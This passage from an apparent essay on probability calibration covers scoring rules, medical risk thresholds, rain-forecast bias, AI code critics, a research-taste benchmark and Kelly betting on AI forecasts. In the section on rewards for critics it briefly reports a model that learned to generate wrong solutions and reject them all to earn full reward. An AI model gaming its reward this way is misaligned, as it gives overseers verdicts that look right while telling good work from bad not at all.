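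Brier scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If 2.7% of patients have a disease, a forecaster who gives every patient a 2.7% probability has a Brier score of 0.026, which looks excellent. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* advises against comparing the scores of models tested on different populations, and recommends reporting the Brier score with a calibration plot and, for clinical use, net benefit.

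The choice of threshold range can change which model a hospital should pick. Flores and colleagues tested four models that predict breast cancer, where a high enough risk is a reason to prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen. Medical sources put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Two of the models were logistic regressions and two used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One of the XGBoost models was trained with a focus on the 2% threshold. It had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, and its AUC of 0.591 was lower than the logistic models' 0.601 and 0.606. A hospital choosing by either measure would have rejected it. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, its bounded score was 18% better than the other models' scores. An advantage near 2% is to be expected from training focused on that threshold.

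Few researchers evaluate models in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to classify the evaluation measures in 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. They then repeated part of the work with a stronger model and checked a few papers by hand. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 56% at ICML, a general conference, and 61% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, which covers health, 79% reported AUC and 34% reported accuracy. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. Measuring accuracy amounts to using a fixed threshold of 50%, which treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate.

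### Where the costs belong

A developer who knows that misses are worse than false alarms may want to include that in the model's training. Suppose the developer trains on squared error but counts the error three times when the event happens. If the true probability is q and the model states p, the expected penalty is

3q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 3q / (1 + 2q), so the best report for a true probability of 0.2 is 0.43. The weighting triples the odds, from 1:4 to 3:4.

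A user who knew the number was inflated in this way could apply a threshold of 50% to it. A stated 50% corresponds to a true 25%, the correct threshold for someone who considers misses three times as bad as false alarms. But a user who takes the number at face value will apply the 25% threshold to it, and will then act when the true probability is 20%, at a loss of 0.05. Since a stated 25% corresponds to a true 10%, this user behaves as if misses were nine times as bad as false alarms, because the factor of three is applied twice, in the training and in the threshold.

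Larger weights do more damage. If the developer of the cancer model counts each missed cancer nine times in training, and the doctor still orders a biopsy whenever the stated risk is above 10%, patients will have biopsies at any true risk above 1.2%. The model will put the risk at 16% for someone whose true risk is 2%.

Some researchers produce the same distortion when they rebalance training data to help a model learn about a rare disease, by duplicating patients who have it or leaving out some who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, making the two groups equal in size has the same effect as counting each sick patient nine times. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that such corrections made logistic regression models strongly overstate risk, without improving their AUC. The overstatement is worse for rarer diseases. For ovarian tumours, it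 could lead doctors to refer women for specialised surgery too readily. A literature review in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* notes that lowering the decision threshold can sometimes achieve similar gains without damaging calibration.

An evaluator can emphasise misses without distorting the probabilities by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. Stating the true probability leads to the right choice at every threshold, so it remains the best report however the thresholds are weighted. A weight of 1/c, for example, emphasises low thresholds. Adding up the weighted costs as before gives a penalty of s if the event does not happen and −ln s − (1 − s) if it does. For a true probability of 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.32 for stating 0.2 and 0.40 for stating 0.43. Under this rule, the error for patients with a stated risk of 8% counts about three quarters as much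 as the error for those at 90% (0.018 and 0.024), while under the Brier score it counts one eleventh as much.

A scoring rule can also put extra weight on a single threshold. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) shows that the Brier score stays strictly proper if a fixed penalty is added whenever the class given the highest probability turns out to be wrong, as long as a fixed rule settles ties. With two classes, adding this penalty is the same as putting extra weight on the 50% threshold.

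### Rain forecasts that lean towards rain

A weather company might overstate the chance of rain on purpose, because customers mind getting unexpectedly soaked more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. This would also count that preference twice, because people who hate getting wet already take an umbrella when the stated chance of rain is low.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found a bias in this direction. The study compared the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months in 2004–2006 with hourly rainfall records. It rained on only 5.5% of the 4,930 occasions when the same-day forecast was 20%. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated. In the warm half of the year, the average same-day forecast was almost 9 percentage points too high.

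The bias harmed only people who were already cautious. Someone with a 10% threshold who believed a 20% forecast carried an umbrella unnecessarily and lost 0.045 on each such day, while someone with a 30% threshold left it at home and lost nothing.

Bickel and Kim suggest a technical cause for this bias and do not show that the company intended it. The company's forecasters edited a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so a dry description gave the software little basis for distinguishing 5% from 20%. The forecasters still seem to have improved the forecasts considerably, since the forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which people rarely edited, were less accurate than stating the average frequency of rain.

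A later table for California and Nevada, published by Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) as *TWC West*, shows a smaller gap. When the company forecast a 20% chance of rain there between 2008 and 2010, it rained about 16% of the time. The table covers only one region and combines forecasts for different numbers of days ahead, so the smaller gap does not prove that the company had fixed the problem.

### Choosing a threshold for a model that may be miscalibrated

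A doctor may suspect that a model is miscalibrated but be unable to correct it without knowing the direction of the error. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, work out which threshold has the smallest worst-case regret in this situation, where regret is how much better the doctor could have done with another threshold.

In their example, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 5%, and the model gives a patient 4%. If every stated probability may be up to 3 points off, the true risk is between 1% and 7%. Treating the patient could then do at most 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 more harm than not treating, and not treating could do at most 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02 more harm than treating. Not treating has the smaller worst case, so the doctor should not treat, just as with a calibrated model. If the error may be up to 8 points, the true risk is between 0% and 12%. The worst case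 is then 0.05 for treating and 0.07 for not treating, so the doctor should treat.

The difference arises because a risk can't be below zero. An error of 8 points has room to raise the true risk to 12%, but it can lower it only to 0%. In general, if each stated probability may be off by up to α and the ordinary threshold is c, the doctor should

- keep the threshold c if it is between α and 1 − α;
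- use 2c − α if c is between α/2 and α;
- treat everyone if c is below α/2.

Similarly, at the other end, doctors should treat no one if c is above 1 − α/2. One mistake being worse than the other is therefore not enough to justify a lower threshold. The doctor who orders biopsies at 10% should keep that threshold unless the possible error is more than 10 points.

If the doctor knows only that the average error (the ECE) is at most α, the errors may be concentrated in the patients for whom they matter most. The threshold still doesn't change when c is between α and 1 − α, but outside that range it moves much faster. For c = 5% and α = 6%, the threshold falls to 4% if the limit applies to each error, but to the smallest value the model can state if the limit applies only to the average.

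Rothblum and Yona tested the method on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained a model on few patients, adjusting the threshold improved decisions on average. With more training data the model was better calibrated, and allowing for large errors made decisions considerably worse. They also trained a model without data on which patients had suffered a lack of oxygen. It was poorly calibrated for those patients, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. Allowing for an average error of 0.2 effectively removed this harm. With that allowance, however, the formula means treating everyone when c is below about 17% and no one when it is above about 83%, whatever the model predicts.

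Sometimes we know that a model's errors cancel out within certain groups of patients, but not how large they are. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study one such condition, *decision calibration*. For the 10% biopsy threshold, it requires the average stated risk to match the true frequency among all patients above the threshold, and also among all those below it, though individual numbers may still be wrong. The researchers prove that a user who knows only that this condition holds, and wants the best worst-case result, can't do better than to take the stated risks at face value.

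This holds for a yes-or-no decision because the total harm from ordering biopsies for everyone above 10% depends only on how many of them have cancer, which the condition fixes. The same is true of sending home everyone below 10%. Following the model therefore causes exactly as much harm as its numbers imply, however the errors are distributed. Any other policy would do at least as much harm if each patient's number happened to be right, and the doctor can't rule that out.

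Miscalibration can still cause a loss when this condition holds. Suppose half of the patients below the threshold have a stated risk of 8% and a true risk of 14%, and the other half have a stated risk of 6% and a true risk of 0%. The average stated risk and the average true risk are both 7%, so the condition holds, but the doctor loses 0.04 on each patient in the first half. Avoiding that loss would require a record detailed enough to distinguish the two halves.

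Recalibrating with bins gives a different guarantee, that stated and true risks match on average within each bin. Kiyani and colleagues show that the best worst-case policy under this guarantee is to act on the bin's average. If a bin runs from 5% to 15% and its average is 9%, the doctor should order no biopsies in that bin, even for a patient with a stated risk of 14%. Placing a bin boundary at the decision threshold avoids this problem, because acting on a bin's average then leads to the same decision as acting on each patient's stated risk.

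They also tested a cautious policy on predictions of bicycle hire and house prices, using a weaker guarantee that ordinary training on squared error provides. On normal test data, the cautious policy earned less than a policy that took the predictions at face value, by 2% for bicycles and 4% for houses. When the researchers altered the outcomes to harm the face-value policy as much as the guarantee allowed, the cautious policy earned 5% more for bicycles and 7% more for houses.

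## Critics that look for faults in code, answers and research

An AI critic is a model that examines a piece of work, such as a code change, an answer or a research plan, and reports faults in it. A red-teamer looks for faults by trying inputs that might make a system fail. Either can attach a probability to each possible fault. People use these probabilities to decide what to read first, to raise an alarm when a probability exceeds a fixed level, and to estimate the total number of faults. Software reviewers need to know where to look first because they usually have time to read only a small part of the code, whereas a hospital can order a biopsy for every patient above its threshold.

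### One error, three uses

Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes, 20 of which contain a serious fault, and its reviewers can read only 50 of the changes. One critic gives each change a calibrated probability of containing a serious fault, and another critic gives triple that probability.

| Changes | Faults among them | Calibrated critic | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 150 | 6 | 4% | 12% |
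| 800 | 4 | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If the reviewers read the 50 highest-ranked changes, they read the same ones with either critic and find the same 10 faults, so the tripling does no harm.

Suppose the team's software raises an alarm for every change the critic rates above 10%. The calibrated critic sets off 50 alarms, and the tripled one 200. If reviewers take the tripled critic's alarms as they arrive and stop after 50, they will find about 4 faults instead of 10. If the team reviews all 200, it finds 6 more faults than with the calibrated critic, but the other 144 extra reviews find nothing. With an alarm level of 10%, a missed fault is as bad as nine unnecessary reviews, so those 144 reviews are as bad as 16 missed faults. After subtracting the 6 extra faults found, the team is worse off by the equivalent of 10 missed faults.

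The expected number of faults is the sum of the probabilities, which is 20 for the calibrated critic and 60 for the one that triples them. Once the reviewers have dealt with the top 50 changes, 10 faults remain, but the tripled probabilities of the remaining changes add up to 30. A manager who releases software only when fewer than 15 faults are expected would hold it back unnecessarily. A critic that divided every probability by three would do more harm. It would rank the changes in the same order, but no change would reach the alarm level and the expected total would be under 7, so the manager would release the software with all 20 faults.

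Reviewers who read the top 50 can notice the tripling, because the critic's probabilities add up to 30 faults there and they find 10. The probabilities for the 800 changes at the bottom take much more reading to check. If reviewers read 50 of those changes at random, they will find no faults 78% of the time if the true frequency is 0.5%, and 47% of the time if it is 1.5%. Anyone who relies on the total needs these low probabilities to be right.

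### An error that changes the order

Suppose instead that the critic is calibrated except for one type of fault, the timing errors that can occur when two parts of a program run at once. Of the 150 changes with a 4% risk, 50 look as if they might contain such an error. The critic gives each of these a 24% risk, which puts them at the top of the list, ahead of the changes with a true risk of 20%. The reviewers spend all their time on them and find 2 faults instead of 10.

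The usual measures barely show the damage. The ECE is only 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the critic that tripled every probability without harming the ranking. The AUC, which measures discrimination over all pairs of cases, falls only from 0.84 to 0.82, because most pairs include one of the 800 low-risk changes that nobody would have read. A team that can read 50 changes should measure the share of faults in the top 50, which falls from 50% to 10%.

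Recalibration can repair this error if the critic gives 24% only to these changes. Because only 4% of them were faulty on record, recalibration will move them back down the list. But suppose the critic had given them 20%, the same as the riskiest group. The combined record would then have 12 faults per 100 changes, and recalibration would assign 12% to all of them. Reviewers who picked 50 of those 100 at random would find about 6 faults, rather than the 10 in the riskiest group. To recover the other 4, the team would need a critic that names the type of fault and a separate record for each type.

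### OpenAI's critic of 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) examines the balance between missed faults and false alarms, using models that are now several generations old. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes a passage of the code and explains what is wrong with it, but doesn't state a probability.

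The researchers needed code with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which contractors had noticed earlier while rating its answers. These mistakes were easier to spot and less severe than the inserted bugs.

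Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique

- pointed out the known bug;
- missed any other clear and severe problem;
- contained at least one nitpick;
- contained at least one fake problem.

They also gave each critique an overall rating. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained CriticGPT to score well on that model.

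Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own mistakes and over 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did, mainly because they made fewer comments. They also invented far fewer bugs and raised far fewer nitpicks.

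Two measures describe this balance. *Recall* is the share of real faults that a critic reports, and *precision* is the share of its reports that are real faults. In the code-review example, the calibrated critic with a 10% alarm level has a recall of 50% and a precision of 20%. Tripling the probabilities raises recall to 80% and lowers precision to 8%. Lowering the calibrated critic's alarm level to 3.3% would have the same effect.

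McAleese and colleagues could move CriticGPT along the same kind of curve without retraining it. For each piece of code they generated 28 candidate critiques, added a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score, and chose the critique with the highest total. By changing the bonus they could get an average of two, three, four or five comments per critique. Longer critiques missed fewer severe problems but contained more spurious ones. The researchers used four comments for their main results but didn't know which setting was best, or how much harm a missed problem or a spurious one would do. To find the best setting, they would have had to collect data and train a new assistant at each one, which was too expensive.

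Adding a person improved the balance between real and invented bugs more than changing the critique's length did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and sometimes added their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. The critic may have picked out worse answers, and the critiques may also have swayed the reviewers. A precision of 24% is high enough for someone who considers a missed problem nine times as bad as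 a wasted review, but too low for someone who considers them equally bad.

Reviewers found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest. The score is not a probability, but someone who only needs to know what to read first can use a score like this without calibrating it.

A single probability can also leave out faults that a written critique would point to. The researchers trained separate classifiers to estimate the probability that someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A team that read only the code to which the classifier gave a high probability of tampering would have missed those bugs.

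In one experiment, however, critiques from an early model made no significant difference to how accurately contractors judged code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. The researchers had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard to tell apart, and the model could not spot the bugs in them.

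### Rewards that set the alarm level

A developer can also use training to set how readily a critic reports a fault. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to critique solutions to mathematics problems and end each critique with a verdict of correct or wrong. In the standard version, the model earns a reward of 0.7 for any right verdict and nothing for a mistaken one. In a variant, it earns 0.8 for rejecting a wrong solution and 0.6 for accepting a correct one.

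Let w be the probability that a solution is wrong. Rejecting it earns 0.8w on average and accepting it earns 0.6(1 − w), so rejecting pays more when

w > 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 43%.

The threshold is 50% with equal rewards and 57% with the two rewards swapped. To make the critic reject anything with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, a developer would set the reward for a correct rejection at nine times the reward for a correct acceptance.

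As predicted, the critic, a 7-billion-parameter model, had higher precision and lower recall when the higher reward was for rejecting, and the reverse when the rewards were swapped. These figures evidently refer to the verdict "correct", so their meaning is reversed for someone looking for faults. The higher reward for rejecting led to more false alarms, but the solutions the critic accepted were more often right.

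In the medical example, a developer who counted missed cancers several times in training distorted the model's probabilities. Here the critic gives only a verdict, so it states no probability that could be distorted. But everyone who uses the critic gets the developer's threshold. A user who weighs missed faults against false alarms differently can't apply their own threshold, because the verdict doesn't show whether the chance of a fault was 45% or 95%.

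The mix of cases in training has a similar effect. About 10% of the model's own solutions were correct early in training and about 45% later, so a critic trained on a random sample of them would lean towards rejecting everything. Yang and colleagues therefore kept one correct and one wrong solution for each problem, which raised the critic's accuracy on a balanced test from 74.9% to 78.6%.

But a critic that states probabilities will overstate the risk where faults are rare if it was trained on equal numbers of faulty and sound examples, as the medical models did. If 2% of code changes are faulty, a stated 50% would correspond to a true probability of 2%, and a stated 90% to about 16%. The changes would still be ranked in the same order, but an alarm threshold chosen on the training data would give reviewers too many false alarms. CriticGPT's training data also contained many faults, since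 it was mostly code with inserted bugs.

A critic can even earn full reward without telling good work from bad. In one setting, Yang and colleagues rewarded a model only for its critiques while it still generated the solutions it judged. The model seems to have learned to produce wrong solutions and reject them all, which made every verdict right even though a critic that rejects everything has no discrimination.

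A critic can also reach the right verdict but give a wrong explanation. When half the solutions are wrong, random guessing earns the reward half the time, so training can reinforce critiques that describe nonexistent faults. To reduce this, the researchers had the model revise the solution using the critique, and increased the reward if the revision was correct. The critic's verdicts and the model's own solutions improved. This method requires problems with known answers, which a critic of research proposals seldom has.

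### Research proposals, where the ranking itself fails

Recalibration can correct a critic's exaggeration, but it can't help a critic distinguish better work from worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. For each pair, a model gives the probability that a researcher scored the first proposal higher. The benchmark counts the first proposal as the model's choice if that probability is above 50%, and the second if it is below.

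The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so hardly any of the models did measurably better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

Suppose a model compares two proposals at a time, states 80% for the one it prefers, and is right half the time. Recalibration changes every 80% to 50%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give no reason to choose one proposal over the other. A funder would no longer be misled and would know to ask someone else, but the model still couldn't help them find the better proposal.

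Some of the probabilities also depended on the order of the two proposals, which should be irrelevant. Swapping the order changed the probability that a model gave to the same proposal by 25 percentage points on average for the least consistent model, and by about 4 for Fable 5. Part of this change was random variation that also appeared when the models were asked the same question twice. Models with larger shifts tended to be less accurate, even though the benchmark averages over both orders. A recalibration curve cannot correct a probability whose meaning depends on which proposal comes first.

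A model that is reliably wrong can still be useful, because a reader can do the opposite of what it recommends. Something similar happened on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right on only 31% of these when it could see the question, compared with 69% on the other 74 pairs. The models seem to have judged how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs are too few to justify reversing a model's choices, and hiding the question is safer anyway.

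The models' ratings also contained useful information that their choices didn't reflect. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, and separately which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings were almost unrelated to the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51) but had little to do with the models' choices. Weighting the same models' ratings differently might therefore give a better ranking. That would change the order of the proposals, which adjusting the final probability can't do unless it reverses the model's choices.

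The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Judging alone, they agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, the judgments they called strongly confident matched those of outsiders 68% of the time, while their less confident judgments stayed near chance. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments with a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which raised the estimate for people to 77%. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Removing them leaves 52 pairs and shrinks the gap between people and Fable 5 from 17 percentage points to about 8.

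In the online discussion of *TASTE*, readers also objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments before revising them, while the models had no such chance. The benchmark's co-author replied that a reasoning model should gain more from extra thinking time than from a simulated discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but most models didn't improve. The co-author also accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another reader pointed out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models couldn't search the web, so the results may not reflect the best judgment of either group.

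### Do readers already discount AI-made evidence?

Baig and colleagues built their benchmark because rapid progress in AI may make it necessary to automate safety research. Opponents of automating it can argue that AI systems will produce overconfident evidence, and that developers who believe this evidence will rely on safety measures that fail. Supporters can reply that readers already know AI systems exaggerate, and discount what the systems write.

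Discounting is a form of recalibration, so it works well when the exaggeration is uniform. Suppose that AI-written reports give each of many safety measures a 90% chance of working. Half the reports are about measures that people can test right away, and 90% of those measures work. The other half are about measures for future systems, and only 50% of those work. Over all the reports, 70% is the right number, and a sceptical reader might discount every report to that level. The rule from the rain example gives the average loss per report for readers who adopt a measure above a threshold of 80% or 60%:

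| Reader | Loss at 80% threshold | Loss at 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Discounts every report to 70% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Discounts only reports on future systems, to 50% | 0 | 0 |

At the 80% threshold, a reader who applies the general discount avoids most of the harm but also rejects measures that work. At the 60% threshold the discount changes nothing, because 70% is still above the threshold and the reader adopts every measure. Only a reader who knows which kind of report to distrust avoids all the harm without rejecting measures that work.

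Becoming that reader is hard because people learn how far to trust a source by seeing how its claims turn out, and in this example they see that only for the measures they can test. A stated probability of 90% is accurate for those measures, so a reader with an excellent memory for results would conclude that no discount is needed. Baig and colleagues note that misalignment research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, with no established truth to check the forecasts against.

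Models may also become much better at research that people can check. In the discussion of *TASTE*, the benchmark's co-author expects developers to build tests with clear measures of success and improve models against them, but is unsure how well the models' judgment will carry over to questions that are hard to check. If it carries over badly, the models' success on checkable questions will lead readers to trust them too much on the harder ones.

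In OpenAI's study, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, but their finished critiques still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than critiques that people wrote alone. This is some evidence that readers discount a critic's claims too little, even when they know that the comments came from a model and can run the code to check them.

Readers can't trust evidence less for being AI-written if they don't know that an AI wrote it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, the best of 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Neither proposal seems to have greatly impressed the selectors, but two cases can't show how often a weak one would be selected.

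Instead of applying a general discount, one can judge each piece of evidence on its merits, but the same researchers' experience suggests that this takes a lot of work. Their reviewers spent 90 minutes alone on each batch of 15 proposals and then an hour discussing the batch with a partner. In these discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose mainly because one of the two had misread the proposal.

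## Forecasters whose probabilities are turned into bets

Forecasts of elections and football matches are easier to check than claims about how a safety measure will work on future systems, because the outcome is known by a set date. Until then, people can bet on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs $0.50, the true chance of the event is 60%, and an AI forecaster states 90%. A trader who follows the forecast and buys one contract earns $0.60 − $0.50 = $0.10 on average. A calibrated forecast of 60% would lead to the same purchase and the same profit, because the price is the decision threshold and both forecasts are above it.

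But a trader also has to decide how many contracts to buy. If the number depends on how far the forecast is above the price, the 30-point error can turn a good bet into a ruinous one.

### Kelly's rule for the size of a stake

The best-known rule for sizing bets is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a bettor chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is the right quantity for someone who bets repeatedly, because gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next. For example, doubling your money and then losing three quarters of it leaves you with half your original amount.

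Let the price be q, the trader's probability p, and the share of wealth staked f. Each dollar staked buys 1/q contracts, so a win multiplies wealth by 1 + f(1 − q)/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The expected log growth is

p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(1 − q)(1 − f) = (1 − p)(q + f(1 − q)), which simplifies to

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

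A trader who believes the AI's 90% therefore stakes 0.4/0.5 = 80% of their wealth, and one with a calibrated forecast stakes 20%. Since the event really has a 60% chance, their expected log growth per bet is

- 0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 = −0.29 for the first trader;
- 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = +0.02 for the second.

If each makes ten such bets and wins six, the first trader's $100 shrinks to about $5 and the second's grows to $122. The first trader's average wealth still rises by 16% per bet, because every dollar staked earns 20 cents on average. But that average depends on rare runs of luck, since the trader comes out ahead only with at least eight wins out of ten, which has a 17% chance.

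| Stated probability | Average profit on one contract | Kelly stake | Expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0.10 | 10% | +0.015 |
| 60% (calibrated) | $0.10 | 20% | +0.020 |
| 65% | $0.10 | 30% | +0.015 |
| 70% | $0.10 | 40% | −0.002 |
| 80% | $0.10 | 60% | −0.085 |
| 90% | $0.10 | 80% | −0.291 |

Small errors in either direction cost little. Overstating the chance by 10 points doubles the stake and wipes out the growth, and larger overstatements cause steeply rising losses.

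Smaller errors can do damage when the price is close to $1. If a contract costs $0.98 and the forecaster states 99%, Kelly's rule stakes half the trader's wealth on a one-point disagreement with the price. If the true chance is 97%, the forecaster's two-point error makes the expected log growth −0.011 per bet.

Under Kelly's rule, a bettor who relies on a forecast probability p when the market price is q has their wealth multiplied by p/q after a win and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) after a loss. The expected log growth of their wealth is the forecaster's expected log score minus the market price's. Their wealth grows in the long run only if the forecaster beats the market on that score. A bettor who believes a forecast of 100% stakes everything and loses it all if the event doesn't happen.

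### Staking less, and staking by mistake

Traders who distrust their own probabilities usually stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of it, because its probability is only an estimate. In the example, this cuts the stake from 80% to 20%, which is what a calibrated forecaster would have staked. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount is the same as moving the forecast three quarters of the way towards the market price and then staking the full Kelly amount, so it roughly recalibrates the forecast. If the forecast was already calibrated, however, staking 5% instead of 20% reduces log growth from 0.020 to 0.009.

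A staking rule helps only if the agent follows it. In *KellyBench* (2026), which tests models on long sequences of bets, nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but many then used flat stakes or round numbers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a fractional Kelly stake but never managed to run it. Its season ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining money on one football match.

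Forecasters who mostly agree can still get very different returns if they bet differently. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) followed four AI agents through 104 matches. They mostly picked the same winners, but their betting returns ranged from −18.1% for Claude to +10.3% for Grok. The study attributes the spread to how much each agent staked and how far it took the price into account. Claude staked the least and backed draws and underdogs most often. A flat $100 bet on the market's favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the agents made. However, one tournament is a short record, and favourites won more often in this one than their prices implied.

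### Prophet Arena: three measures and three rankings

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on a much larger set of real events. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, adds 20 new events a day from live prediction markets. A search model collects news about each event. Every forecasting model receives the same news and the current market prices, then states a probability for each contract. The published results cover 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, and 72,136 contracts. A single event can have many contracts, such as one for each team in a championship. The results exclude forecasts made in the last three hours before an outcome, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

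They scored each model by its Brier score, its ECE and its market return. To calculate the return, they simulated betting $1 on every contract, choosing "yes" or "no" by which looked like better value, and averaged the payouts. A return of $1.00 means breaking even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
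| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

The Brier scores are close together, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The three measures rank the models differently. Grok-4 has the second-best Brier score of the five but only the fourth-best return, while Claude Sonnet 4 is the best calibrated but has the third-best Brier score. The market price has a better Brier score than four of the models but the worst ECE in the table. No model broke even. The market's own probabilities give no reason to prefer either side of a contract, so its $0.90 is roughly what betting without insight returned. The returns have margins of error of 4 to 10 cents, too wide to be sure of their order.

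The return depends on whether the forecast is above or below the contract's price, while the Brier score depends on how close the forecast is to the truth. Flat stakes of $1 also make tiny errors on cheap contracts expensive. Suppose a contract costs $0.02, the true chance is 1% and the model states 3%. A $1 bet buys 50 contracts and returns $0.50 on average, losing half the stake, but the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. Yang and colleagues found that their best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, did much better than the worst one on forecasts below 10% and above 90%. Such forecasts are common, which helps explain the gap in returns.

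Flat stakes protect an overconfident forecaster, just as buying a single contract does. The benchmark's trader spends $1 on contracts priced at $0.50 whether the model states 60% or 90%, so this kind of overconfidence doesn't affect the return.

### Turning accuracy into profit

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can bet in a way that is sure to make money on average, but that the obvious betting methods don't guarantee this. Three of them also worked on Prophet Arena. Kagan works at Kalshi Research, which is part of the Kalshi exchange. Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it benefits if people believe that AI can trade profitably.

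One of their examples has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | $0.80 | 10% |
| B | 32% | $0.10 | 10% |
| C | 4% | $0.10 | 80% |

Both the forecast and the market prices are badly wrong, but the forecast gets a better Brier score because it is slightly closer to the truth, with a total squared distance of 0.92 against 0.98. With several outcomes, Kelly's rule spends a share of wealth on each outcome equal to its stated probability. Each dollar of wealth then buys 0.8 contracts on A, 3.2 on B and 0.4 on C, which together pay out $0.72 on average, so the forecaster loses an average of 28% of their money despite being more accurate than the market.

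Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to Kelly's assumption that the forecast probabilities are the true ones. The specific error was giving outcome C only 4% when the market gave it 10%. This made the forecast worse than the market on the log score, which determines how well Kelly betting does.

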